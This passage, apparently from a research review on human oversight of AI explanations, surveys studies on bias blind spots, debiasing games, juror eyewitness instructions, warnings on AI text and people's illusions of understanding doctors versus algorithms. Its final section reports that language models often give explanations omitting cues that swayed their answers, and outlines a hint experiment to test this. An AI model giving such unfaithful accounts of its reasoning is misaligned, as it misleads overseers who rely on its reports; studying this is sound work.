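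Mandel and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the task is worded. Researchers typically describe a bias that people show, then ask respondents how far the average person shows it. Respondents have good reason to agree that the average person does, because the researchers have just said so. But the researchers have said nothing about each respondent individually, so respondents are free to rate themselves differently. As this explanation predicts, ratings of the self varied more than ratings of others, and more people rated others above the middle of the scale than rated themselves above it (74% against 50% in the larger experiment).

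This evidence is fairly weak too. People know more about themselves than about an average stranger, which could also make self-ratings more varied, and the higher ratings for others are nearly the blind spot itself. Mandel and colleagues did not test whether changing the wording shrank the blind spot. In the first surveys, though, people rated their own parents as about as unbiased as themselves, which does support Mandel and colleagues. Introspection can't easily explain that result, since nobody can look inside a parent's mind.

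If the wording explanation is right, it may also explain the education study's result. Students who read the *Science* article learned that unnoticed influences affect everybody, so they could no longer justify treating themselves as exceptions. This could have changed their ratings without any deeper change in how they thought about their own judgements.

### Whether the blind spot gets in the way of learning

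The blind spot would matter more to an overseer if it affected what people do. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built a questionnaire covering 14 biases to measure how much less biased than others people claim to be, then used it to predict behaviour.

In one study, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, they saw what they thought was another participant's guess and could revise their own. People with a small blind spot (one standard deviation below average) moved their estimates 22% of the way towards the other guess on average, compared with 16% for people with a large one.

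Most participants probably gave the advice too little weight, since it was really the average of two people's guesses. However, the study did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad. Someone who discounts all advice a little more has a stricter threshold for accepting it, but may be no worse at recognising which advice to take.

Another study tested whether people with a large blind spot resist training. The training covered the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining someone's behaviour by their personality when the situation explains it better. Some of the 297 participants read a few sentences describing the error, with advice to consider the situation. The example was concluding that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person. The other participants read about an unrelated study of trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to bring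 out the error.

The short text reduced errors by about 30% on average, a respectable result for so little teaching. It helped people with a small blind spot more, and had no significant effect on those with the highest blind spot scores. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

The study's figures can be read in a less worrying way. Among people who were not trained, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors. Among those who were, the size of the blind spot made practically no difference to the number of errors. So people with a large blind spot performed as well as everyone else after the training, and improved less because they had fewer errors to correct. The study is therefore poor evidence that overseers who think they are unbiased would be unable to learn.

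### Practice and feedback

Longer training has produced changes that last for months. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a video of about half an hour with a computer game of about an hour. Both explained three biases, gave examples and taught strategies for avoiding them. In the game, players also faced situations that tempted them into each bias, received feedback on how biased their decisions had been and worked through practice problems. One experiment covered the blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. The other covered three different biases, including anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one sees.

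The table gives the average reduction in bias, from City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making*, a summary of the research.

| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, immediately | 46% | 19% |
| First experiment, two to three months later | 35% | 20% |
| Second experiment, immediately | 32% | 25% |
| Second experiment, two to three months later | 24% | 19% |

Information alone evidently helps, and its effects lasted. The game did better throughout, but its advantage immediately after training was 27 percentage points in the first experiment and only 7 in the second. Practice and feedback may not explain all of that advantage, because the game also took twice as long and taught some rules of logic and statistics that the video did not.

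Participants knew they were taking these tests. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) examined whether such training affects decisions when nobody mentions bias. The study's 290 participants, graduate business students in Paris, played the game from the first experiment, in which they search for a missing neighbour. In one of their ordinary classes, they also solved a business case that had no apparent connection with the game. Some solved it before playing and some after.

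In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. It was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after taking off in cold weather in 1986. The potential rewards favoured racing. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

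Of the students who had not yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Most trained students therefore still made the wrong choice. Sellier and colleagues describe the difference in their abstract as a 29% reduction, but these percentages give a fall of 13 percentage points, or 19%. The difference was still present in students who had trained more than six weeks earlier.

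Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and those who trained before the case scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. The effect remained after adjusting for that score and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, and who had less reason to differ in other ways. In this group, 48.0% of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it.

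A harder problem is that withdrawing was the right answer for everyone. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions, and students who had only become more cautious would have withdrawn more often too. A second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would have shown whether the training improved their judgement or only made them warier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that trained students gave fewer arguments for racing in their written reasons, which fits a less one-sided search for evidence but also fits greater caution.

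The trained students still had a blind spot when they filled in the questionnaire after the case, but it was about 31% smaller than the untrained group's, a difference of half a standard deviation. It is odd that an hour and a half of play shrank the blind spot by less than a third when reading a short article had eliminated it. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the article's readers gave their ratings almost immediately and the players gave theirs an average of 18 days later. Pronin and Kugler's students may also have been repeating what they had just read.

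Pronin's account of why warnings fail also suggests why feedback might help. If people cannot notice a bias affecting their judgment, telling them about it gives them no evidence that it applies to them. A score showing that they have just made the mistake provides that evidence.

The game also taught procedures that do not depend on noticing a bias. In one exercise, a cake has turned out well after a cook made three substitutions, including honey for sugar, and the player must find out whether the honey was responsible. The correct test is to bake the cake again with sugar and keep everything else the same. An overseer could similarly change only the postcode on a loan application and run it again. Feedback is harder to arrange, because overseers would need to practise on AI self-reports that somebody had already checked for faithfulness, and a bank's ordinary files do not include those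 checks.

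## Jurors and readers warned that a source is unreliable

Few overseers will get an hour of practice with feedback on their mistakes. They are more likely to get a warning, perhaps a page explaining that AI systems often misreport how they reached an answer. American judges have given jurors similar warnings about eyewitnesses since the 1970s, and psychologists have tested whether those warnings work. The comparison is useful because eyewitnesses who identify the wrong person are often sincere, like people who confabulate. More recent experiments have tested warnings about text written by AI.

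### New Jersey's instruction

Many people trust memory too much. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) cites an American survey in which 63% of the public agreed that memory works like a video camera. None of the experts agreed. In 2012, New Jersey's courts introduced an instruction to correct such beliefs. The judge tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording, that stress, distance and poor light can cause mistakes, and that a confident witness may be wrong. The judge also explains how the police can influence a witness. For example, an officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect may unintentionally reveal it to the witness.

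*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction on 335 adults who acted as jurors online. Each watched a roughly 35-minute video of a trial for a robbery and murder at a gas station. The case depended on one witness, who had picked the defendant out of a set of photographs.

In the strong version of the case, the officer showed the witness eight photographs without knowing which one was the suspect, and warned her that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed only five photographs and gave no such warning. The police also asked the witness leading questions and confirmed her choice afterwards. The rest of the evidence was the same. Some jurors heard the New Jersey instruction, and the others heard a shorter one, modelled on Florida's,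 that did not explain how memory fails.

New Jersey's instruction made jurors more sceptical, but no better at telling a strong identification from a weak one. With the shorter instruction, 26% of jurors convicted in the strong case and 23% in the weak case. With New Jersey's, 12% and 9% did. If a conviction in the strong case counts as accepting a good report and a conviction in the weak case as accepting a bad one, discrimination (d′) was close to zero with both instructions, at 0.10 with the shorter one and 0.17 with New Jersey's. The threshold (c) was 0.69 with the shorter instruction and 1.26 with New Jersey's.

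With just over 80 jurors in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the instruction could have widened the gap between the two conviction rates by up to about 16 percentage points. Convictions in the weak case also had little room to fall. Still, whichever instruction they heard, jurors believed they had understood the judge, rating their agreement at about 5.5 on average on a six-point scale. Employers who only ask staff whether they understood their training would similarly learn little about whether it worked.

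A stricter threshold may still be worth having in a criminal trial. David Yokum, one of the researchers, called this an open question in WGBH's *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious of Any Eyewitness* (2016). Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer who handled one of the cases behind the instruction, was sure the scepticism was good, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting guilty people go free.

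Papailiou and colleagues offer several reasons why the jurors did not apply what they had heard. The instruction is often vague about amounts, as when it lists "high" stress as a problem without defining it. Vagueness is at most part of the explanation, because some of the advice was precise. Jurors were told there should be at least six photographs, and the weak case had five. Length may also have played a part, since the judge spoke for about 15 minutes instead of five. Jurors may also have taken the long discussion of eyewitnesses as a sign that this one was not to be trusted. An employer who spends a morning describing the failures of AI could similarly lead staff to distrust it, even if the training also covers how to tell good output from bad.

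In *Henderson Instructions*, a study of 468 adults eligible for jury service, New Jersey's instruction made people generally more sceptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, also found no effect on verdicts from any version of the instruction they tested. The instruction therefore does not consistently reduce convictions, and neither study found that it made jurors more discerning.

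A warning can even make jurors worse at telling strong cases from weak ones. In an earlier experiment by Greene, summarised by Papailiou and colleagues, 41% of jurors who received no warning convicted in a strong case and 3% in a weak one. When the judge gave an older, more general warning about eyewitnesses, 7% convicted in the strong case and 3% in the weak one. Jurors' ability to distinguish the two cases, measured by d′, fell from about 1.65 to 0.41.

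Expert testimony about eyewitnesses has had similar effects. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of studies from before 1995. The testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies, but more discerning in only two of the eight that could test for discernment.

### Teaching jurors what to look for

Some lessons have done better. Richard Wise, a psychologist and lawyer, developed I-I-Eye (for "interview, identification, eyewitness"), which gives people questions to ask in a fixed order. They first ask whether the police interviewed the witness properly or suggested details and boosted the witness's confidence, and then whether the police ran the identification fairly. If there was serious bias, they should assume the testimony is wrong unless the witness had an unusually good view or other evidence strongly supports it. They consider conditions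 at the scene, such as the lighting, only after that.

The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013) describes how Wise and colleagues tested a teaching aid based on the method. They showed 293 psychology students one of three sets of 24 slides. One set taught I-I-Eye, another covered a juror's general duties, and the third explained five factors from a Supreme Court ruling, such as how well the witness saw the culprit. The researchers then gave the students a murder trial transcript, whose strong and weak versions differed on eleven points of police procedure.

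Of the students who learned I-I-Eye, 55% convicted in the strong case and 16% in the weak one. Neither of the other groups distinguished between the cases. The higher conviction rate in the strong case is the most informative result, because students who had only become warier would have convicted less often in both. In explaining their verdicts, the I-I-Eye group often mentioned how the police had conducted the interview and the identification, while the others were more likely to complain about missing fingerprints or blood, which nobody in the transcript had discussed.

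The test favoured I-I-Eye in one respect. The I-I-Eye slides stressed police procedure, which differed between the transcripts, whereas the Supreme Court's factors were largely the same in both.

Later results on I-I-Eye are mixed. *Educating jurors about eyewitness testimony in criminal cases*, a summary by the method's developers in Atlas of Science, reports two further experiments in which people who learned the method could tell strong evidence from weak. *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision-making* (Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2022) reports two more, with 646 people in total. In these, I-I-Eye helped people recognise strong cases but was not particularly effective with weak ones, which is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to use a similar method to catch bad reports.

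Helm's own experiment is closer to a lesson in folk psychology, because it measured people's beliefs about memory as well as their verdicts. In it, 411 British adults gave verdicts on a short written case based on a real wrongful murder conviction. In the strong version, two witnesses independently identified the defendant straight away. In the weak version, the first witness identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the second only after hearing his name from the first. Eight memory experts read the weak version, and all would have acquitted.

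Some participants first read a basic warning that honest and convincing witnesses can be mistaken. Others read a "training" text that described research on false memories, gave examples and explained how the errors arise, for instance when people recognise a face but forget where they saw it. A third group read neither.

The training changed people's beliefs. After it, 71% agreed that witnesses sometimes identify someone they have seen in another context, compared with 49% without any guidance. The training also reduced convictions in the weak case from 41% to 24%, but left them almost unchanged in the strong case. The basic warning had no significant effect on beliefs or verdicts.

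The table compares the three experiments. d′ and c are calculated from the conviction rates, and small differences in either between experiments could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment and guidance | Convicted, strong case | Convicted, weak case | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues: shorter instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Papailiou and colleagues: New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |
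| Wise and colleagues: juror's general duties | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Wise and colleagues: Supreme Court's factors | 27% | 36% | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Wise and colleagues: I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Helm: no guidance | 72.1% | 41.2% | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| Helm: training | 73.3% | 23.5% | 1.34 | 0.05 |

Helm's result is the most encouraging sign that better beliefs about minds lead to better judgements of what people report, but it is uncertain. The training's effect was not significantly larger in the weak case than in the strong one (p = 0.096). The training also described almost exactly the kind of error in the weak case. People who held more accurate beliefs about memory convicted less often overall, which could reflect greater scepticism as well as better discernment.

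Specific cues are not always enough to make people more discerning rather than just more suspicious. New Jersey's instruction was full of them, including several that separated the strong case from the weak one. The more successful lessons also showed people how to use the cues, either by putting them in order or by working through examples. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier experiments with scripted cases. The instructions that made people more discerning all tried to educate or train them, and did not simply warn or inform them.

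*Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (Jones and Penrod, 2018) found that a modified version of the New Jersey instruction made jurors more sensitive to how good a view the witness had and to similar conditions, while the original had no effect. Keeping to a single cue may also help. *Keep it simple* (Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) found that concise instructions may help jurors give less weight to how confident a witness sounds in court.

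Timing is another possible reason for the difference, since both Helm's training and the I-I-Eye slides came before the evidence, but an experiment with 431 people didn't support it. In *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026), putting the expert before the eyewitness only made jurors more sceptical, whether or not the lineup had been fair. Expert testimony did make jurors more discerning than no expert testimony, a better result than most older studies found.

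Even good guidance may not help jurors detect subtle differences in reliability. Jones, Bergold and Penrod varied eight features of an eyewitness identification one at a time, and neither the features nor the instructions affected jurors. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined the features into extremely good or extremely poor identifications.

### Judging real witnesses

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the witness's evidence and decided which version was weak. A harder test is to show people real witnesses, some of whom picked the wrong person. In one such study, cited by Helm and Chen, students believed 73% of accurate identifications and 49% of false ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of about 0.64).

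*The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence in sensitizing jurors* (Skalon and Beaudry, 2020) tested instructions used by courts in Victoria, Australia. Each of 232 people watched a video of one of 16 real eyewitnesses. When the police had not steered the witness, people were more likely to believe accurate witnesses than inaccurate ones. Suggestive questioning impaired this ability, and the instructions did not restore it. People who had seen a suggestive procedure became more willing to believe the witness after reading the instructions.

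Helm and Chen asked members of the American public to judge identifications by people who had watched a staged laptop theft. Some received a warning that confident witnesses can be wrong, others received rough figures for how accuracy rises with confidence, and a third group received no guidance. The researchers found no evidence that either kind of guidance helped.

However, people who relied on what witnesses had said judged better than those who drew inferences from the witnesses' manner or the amount of detail they gave. Certain beliefs about memory also correlated with greater accuracy. This correlation does not show that teaching those beliefs would help, but it suggests that what people believe about memory may matter even when a short instruction fails.

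A warning can also mislead jurors. New Jersey's judges tell jurors that a witness's confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy. But a 2017 analysis that Helm and Chen cited found that confidence is quite a good guide when the police run an identification well. The least confident witnesses were right about 65% of the time and the most confident more than 95%. Jurors who followed the judge's advice in those cases would ignore a useful cue.

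### Readers warned about AI text

People who read AI-generated text see warnings much more often than jurors do, though usually shorter ones. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these warnings in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A control group read something that did not argue for the theory. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with statements about the theory, for example that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

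In the first experiment, with 603 people, the article was about as persuasive under ChatGPT's name as under a human author's. Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make false claims. The passage reduced their trust in AI-generated information but had no detectable effect on how much the article influenced them. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes affected neither trust nor the article's influence.

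The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. The warning was longer than in the first experiment and described this tactic. It again reduced trust without significantly reducing the article's influence, although the reduction was close to significant (p = 0.07). Other participants read a correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and listing the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence. When people received both the warning and the correction, their answers no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

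The effects of the correction and the warning were both small and did not differ significantly, so the results do not show that the correction worked better. The correction also spared readers part of the work of judging the article, because it identified that particular article as misleading. An overseer reading an AI system's account of its own reasons seldom has such help from a fact-checker.

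Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws, however suspicious they were. This is plausible, especially in the second experiment, where the article quoted a nonexistent Professor Michael Roberts on tax incentives for start-ups. Nothing in the quotation shows that he is made up, so knowing that AI systems invent professors is much less useful to readers who can't look him up. The researchers also suggest that people may have ignored the warning because they expected to notice any false information themselves, which would be another form of the bias blind spot.

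*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes a follow-up with 400 people that used a misleading AI-generated article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. This time, a warning alone reduced both trust in AI and the article's influence. Adding an educational activity strengthened both effects, but the article still influenced people. The three experiments suggest that warnings about AI can modestly reduce people's acceptance of false claims. However, Saraiva and colleagues found that an active component added nothing to the I-I-Eye lesson, so adding an activity does not reliably improve a warning.

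None of these three experiments included an accurate article that argued for a position, so they cannot show whether the warnings made readers more discerning or only more suspicious.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight GPT-4-written posts about health and food, four of them accurate and four repeating known rumours. Some posts carried a red label saying the content had been detected as AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones, so people who saw it distinguished less sharply between the two.

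Lin and Zhang think readers may associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also with coldness, which makes good explanations less convincing. A simpler possibility is that the label just made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that they mostly did not, so less certainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle. Either way, the result may not hold elsewhere. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe both true and false ones less.

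Distrust of AI did not solve the problem. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI than among other readers. It also raised the credibility of false posts less among these people, but only on one of the two topics.

### How far jurors and readers resemble overseers

Jurors have the more similar task, because they must decide whether to believe a sincere account that could be wrong. But testimony describes an event, while a self-report describes the speaker's own reasons, and the two can be wrong in different ways. A verdict is also an indirect measure of belief, since jurors who think a witness is probably right may still acquit because of reasonable doubt.

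The mock jurors also had information that an overseer often lacks. They knew how the police had questioned the witness, and I-I-Eye worked largely by directing their attention to that questioning. A loan officer who sees only the AI system's final paragraph has no comparable record to examine. If the officer can see the whole exchange, they can ask similar questions, such as whether somebody suggested the answer in advance or told the system it was right before asking for its reasons. None of these experiments tested a list of such questions on AI self-reports.

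The readers in Spearing and colleagues' experiments dealt with AI, but they judged claims about economics rather than an AI system's account of itself. They also spent only about ten minutes on the task and had no file to check. An overseer who had a file and time to check it could make better use of a warning.

Jurors and readers also judged only one case or a handful of posts, while overseers judge many. New Jersey's instruction reduced convictions by 14 percentage points in both strong and weak cases. If a warning had the same effect on an overseer, and nine in ten AI self-reports were faithful, the overseer would reject nine additional faithful reports for every additional unfaithful one.

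## Patients comparing doctors with algorithms

Instructions to jurors and warnings about AI text mostly made people accept less of what they heard or read. Learning about human minds could also lead people to accept more from AI, because they often compare a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. A patient who thinks she knows how a dermatologist recognises skin cancer, but doesn't know how an algorithm does, has a reason to choose the dermatologist. She loses that reason if she learns she doesn't understand how the dermatologist does it either.

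In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) examined how people compare doctors with algorithms, using five experiments with 2,699 people in total and then a field test with online advertisements. They conclude that people avoid medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand and partly because people overrate how well they understand doctors.

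### Zips, can openers and dermatologists

The research builds on a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After trying to explain four of them step by step, people rated their understanding lower. People think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that the drop was about half a standard deviation, and that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it.

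Cadario and colleagues applied the same method to medical decisions. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes their first experiment, in which people read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the examination process, wrote down how they thought it worked, and rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, ratings fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the dermatologist. The change for the algorithm, from 3.99 to 3.83, was not significant.

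Trying to explain the process therefore removed a little over a third of the gap between doctor and algorithm. We can't tell from the ratings whether the rest reflected real knowledge. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Gong, Tang and Peng, 2024) tested people's knowledge of a different medical task, mixing drugs for infusions. In one experiment, 130 people in China felt that they understood pharmacists better than robots (5.24 against 4.41). But on three multiple-choice questions about the process, those asked about pharmacists got an average of 1.14 right and those asked about robots got 0.95. Each question had three options, so guessing would give an average of 1.

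When another 130 people tried to explain the process, their sense of understanding pharmacists dropped from 5.65 to 4.51, while their sense of understanding robots stayed at about 3.3. As in the skin-cancer experiment, the drop was bigger for the human.

However, people may lower their second rating because they have become more modest about their knowledge in general, as well as because they have discovered a specific gap in it. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Even people who only copied out a paragraph about a room lowered their ratings, by about half as much as people who had explained something. Comparing doctors with algorithms deals with part of this problem, because both groups wrote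 an explanation and rated themselves twice. But ratings for doctors started higher, so they had further to fall.

### Borrowing one's own point of view

In two more experiments, Cadario and colleagues again found that people felt they understood doctors' decisions better than algorithms'. The researchers attribute this difference to the illusion. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) provide the most detailed evidence on where the illusion comes from in *The Human Black-Box*, part of a companion line of research. They propose that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume the expert does something similar. People do this more readily with a human than with an algorithm because a human seems more like them.

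In one experiment, 400 people considered how a judge or an algorithm assesses the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Some first read that even ordinary people are good at assessing this risk, and others read that ordinary people are very bad at it. Those who read that people are good at it felt they understood the judge better (4.64 against 3.76). What people read made no difference to how well they felt they understood the algorithm (about 4 in both groups).

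In another experiment with 400 people, some participants wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. Their average rating was 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who had not done the exercise. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not significantly change how well people felt they understood it.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices. If Bonezzi and colleagues are right, people who learned how unreliable such guesswork is would be less confident that they understand the doctor.

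### Raising willingness to use an algorithm

In their last two experiments, Cadario and colleagues tested whether explaining how a doctor or an algorithm looks for skin cancer would change people's willingness to use either. Some participants saw a simple diagram of the process. One version described checking a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. The table gives the averages on seven-point scales.

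| | Doctor, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: felt understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: willingness to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Other experiment: felt understanding | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| Other experiment: willingness to use | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

The diagrams almost eliminated the preference for the doctor in one experiment but only about halved it in the other, so a feeling of not understanding algorithms can't be the only reason people avoid them. NYU's *patients trust doctors over medical ai* (2019) reports another reason from nine earlier studies by Longoni, Morewedge and Andrea Bonezzi, in which patients worried that AI would overlook what was unusual about them.

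The field test used two Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times over five days, and people clicked on the second in 6.36% of its displays, compared with 3.29% for the first (an odds ratio of 1.99, or d = 0.38). A click only opened the app's page in a store, so it shows interest rather than use, and the second advertisement may have attracted attention just by being more specific. Still, one sentence can't have taught anyone much about image recognition, so very little information seems to be enough to make an algorithm more appealing.

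The diagrams worked mainly by making people feel that they understood the algorithm, rather than by showing them how little they knew about doctors. We can therefore only infer that better beliefs about human minds would also make people readier to use AI. This is plausible when a patient has to choose between a doctor and an algorithm, but she might also come to trust both less.

Another experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues offers some support for that second possibility. They asked 300 people to imagine failing a video interview for a job. People trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's (4.05 against 2.88), and their sense of understanding statistically accounted for just over a third of the difference. People who first thought about how they differed from a recruiter trusted the recruiter slightly less (3.63). The experiment did not test whether they also trusted the algorithm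 more.

### When it helps to accept more

Suppose a dermatologist misses 15 of every 100 melanomas, an algorithm misses 5, and both raise equally few false alarms. A patient who insists on the dermatologist because she thinks she knows how he examines a mole is choosing the worse test for a bad reason, and correcting her belief would help her.

Now suppose that the algorithm misses 31 in every hundred, the rate that Civio's *Mole or cancer?* (2025) gives for a diagnostic tool that several dermatologists criticised. Josep Malvehy, who directs a skin cancer unit in Barcelona, told Civio that a tool with roughly this error rate was inappropriate for screening in primary care. The patient's reason for refusing is as bad as before, but the refusal now protects her, and correcting her belief could harm her.

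A diagram showing how an algorithm compares moles with a library of photographs would fit a good algorithm and a bad one equally well. It doesn't show how often either one is wrong or which moles it tends to misjudge. If the diagram makes patients more willing to use both, it has lowered their threshold for using an algorithm without improving their ability to tell a good one from a bad one. Cadario and colleagues' experiments were not designed to separate these two effects, because they compared a doctor with an algorithm rather than a good algorithm with a bad one.

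The same problem affects the argument that people hold algorithms to an unfair standard. In three experiments with about 600 people, Bonezzi and colleagues found that people wanted a fuller explanation of a decision from an algorithm than from a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about a third of a point for radiologists and nearly a whole point for recruiters. Someone who learns that judges are hard to understand too can make the standards equal by asking for less explanation from the algorithm or more from the judge. Bonezzi and colleagues warn against demanding more transparency from a more accurate algorithm than from a less accurate human. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, points out that this warning depends heavily on the algorithm being more accurate, and says that clear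 evidence of accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

Later studies give more reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as a sign of good judgement. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised people's feeling of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, but the researchers did not measure whether people had understood the charts correctly. In a medical study covered by HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own assessment.

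Explanations do not always increase acceptance. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz and colleagues found that people followed a fairly simple algorithm's advice less often after reading how it worked, even though they had said they would appreciate transparency. Some explanations may also help people judge an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who thought they might be able to solve a problem, but were not sure, were helped most by explanations that gave points both for and against the answer. These at least gave them something to weigh, unlike a diagram of the general process. The same people seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

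### An explanation nobody reads

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even without reading anything about it. They argue that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. This can lead to what Ostinelli and colleagues call "unfounded reliance" on the algorithm. The effect depends on whom the explanation is for and on whether people think the explanation would help them use the algorithm better.

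This matters for oversight because many systems offer explanations on request. A loan officer with a "show reasons" button may feel better informed than a colleague without one, even if the officer never presses it. A bank that counts the button as a safeguard should check how often its staff use it.

Gong and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same finding. They suggest that hospitals could simply reassure patients that an explanation is available, because this may create an illusion of understanding even in patients who never read it. That might increase the use of a bad service as much as a good one.

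### From choosing a service to checking an answer

Patients in these experiments decided whether they would use a service before seeing any of its output. An overseer must accept or reject a particular recommendation, often with a file to check it against. Someone can be happy to use an AI system and still check each of its answers carefully, so willingness to use a system is a poor measure of how carefully someone oversees it.

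The algorithms did not explain themselves either. The researchers created the diagrams, with advice from the makers of a skin-cancer app, and participants had no reason to suspect that the diagrams were false. An overseer reading a language model's explanation of a loan decision has to consider whether it is false. People's feeling that they understand a decision also can't show whether human and AI decisions are equally opaque. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes an illusion closer to the overseer's situation, in which people assume that an explanation they receive is correct and complete and that whoever gave it understands the subject well.

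If people feel they understand doctors because doctors seem similar to them, they may also come to feel they understand an AI system that gives its reasons in ordinary language. A loan officer could test that feeling by trying to write down, step by step, how the system got from an applicant's file to a refusal. The attempt might expose how little the system's stated reasons explain. But judging by Meyers and colleagues' results, it could also lower the officer's confidence in reasons that deserve it.

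## What language models leave out when they explain themselves

Knowing how people confabulate can help a loan officer judge an AI system's reasons only if those reasons go wrong in similar ways. In some respects this is easier to check with models than with people, because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times with one detail changed, and can sometimes trace the computations behind an answer. They have found that models, like people, often give a sensible explanation that leaves out something that influenced their answer. It is much less clear whether models do this for the same reasons or in the same circumstances as people.

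### The hint experiment

The usual test is a close relative of the stocking experiment, in which shoppers favoured the right-most pair and never mentioned its position. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue towards a different answer, such as a note that a user who is usually right believes it is B.
3. See whether the model switches to B.
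4. If it does, see whether its explanation mentions the cue.

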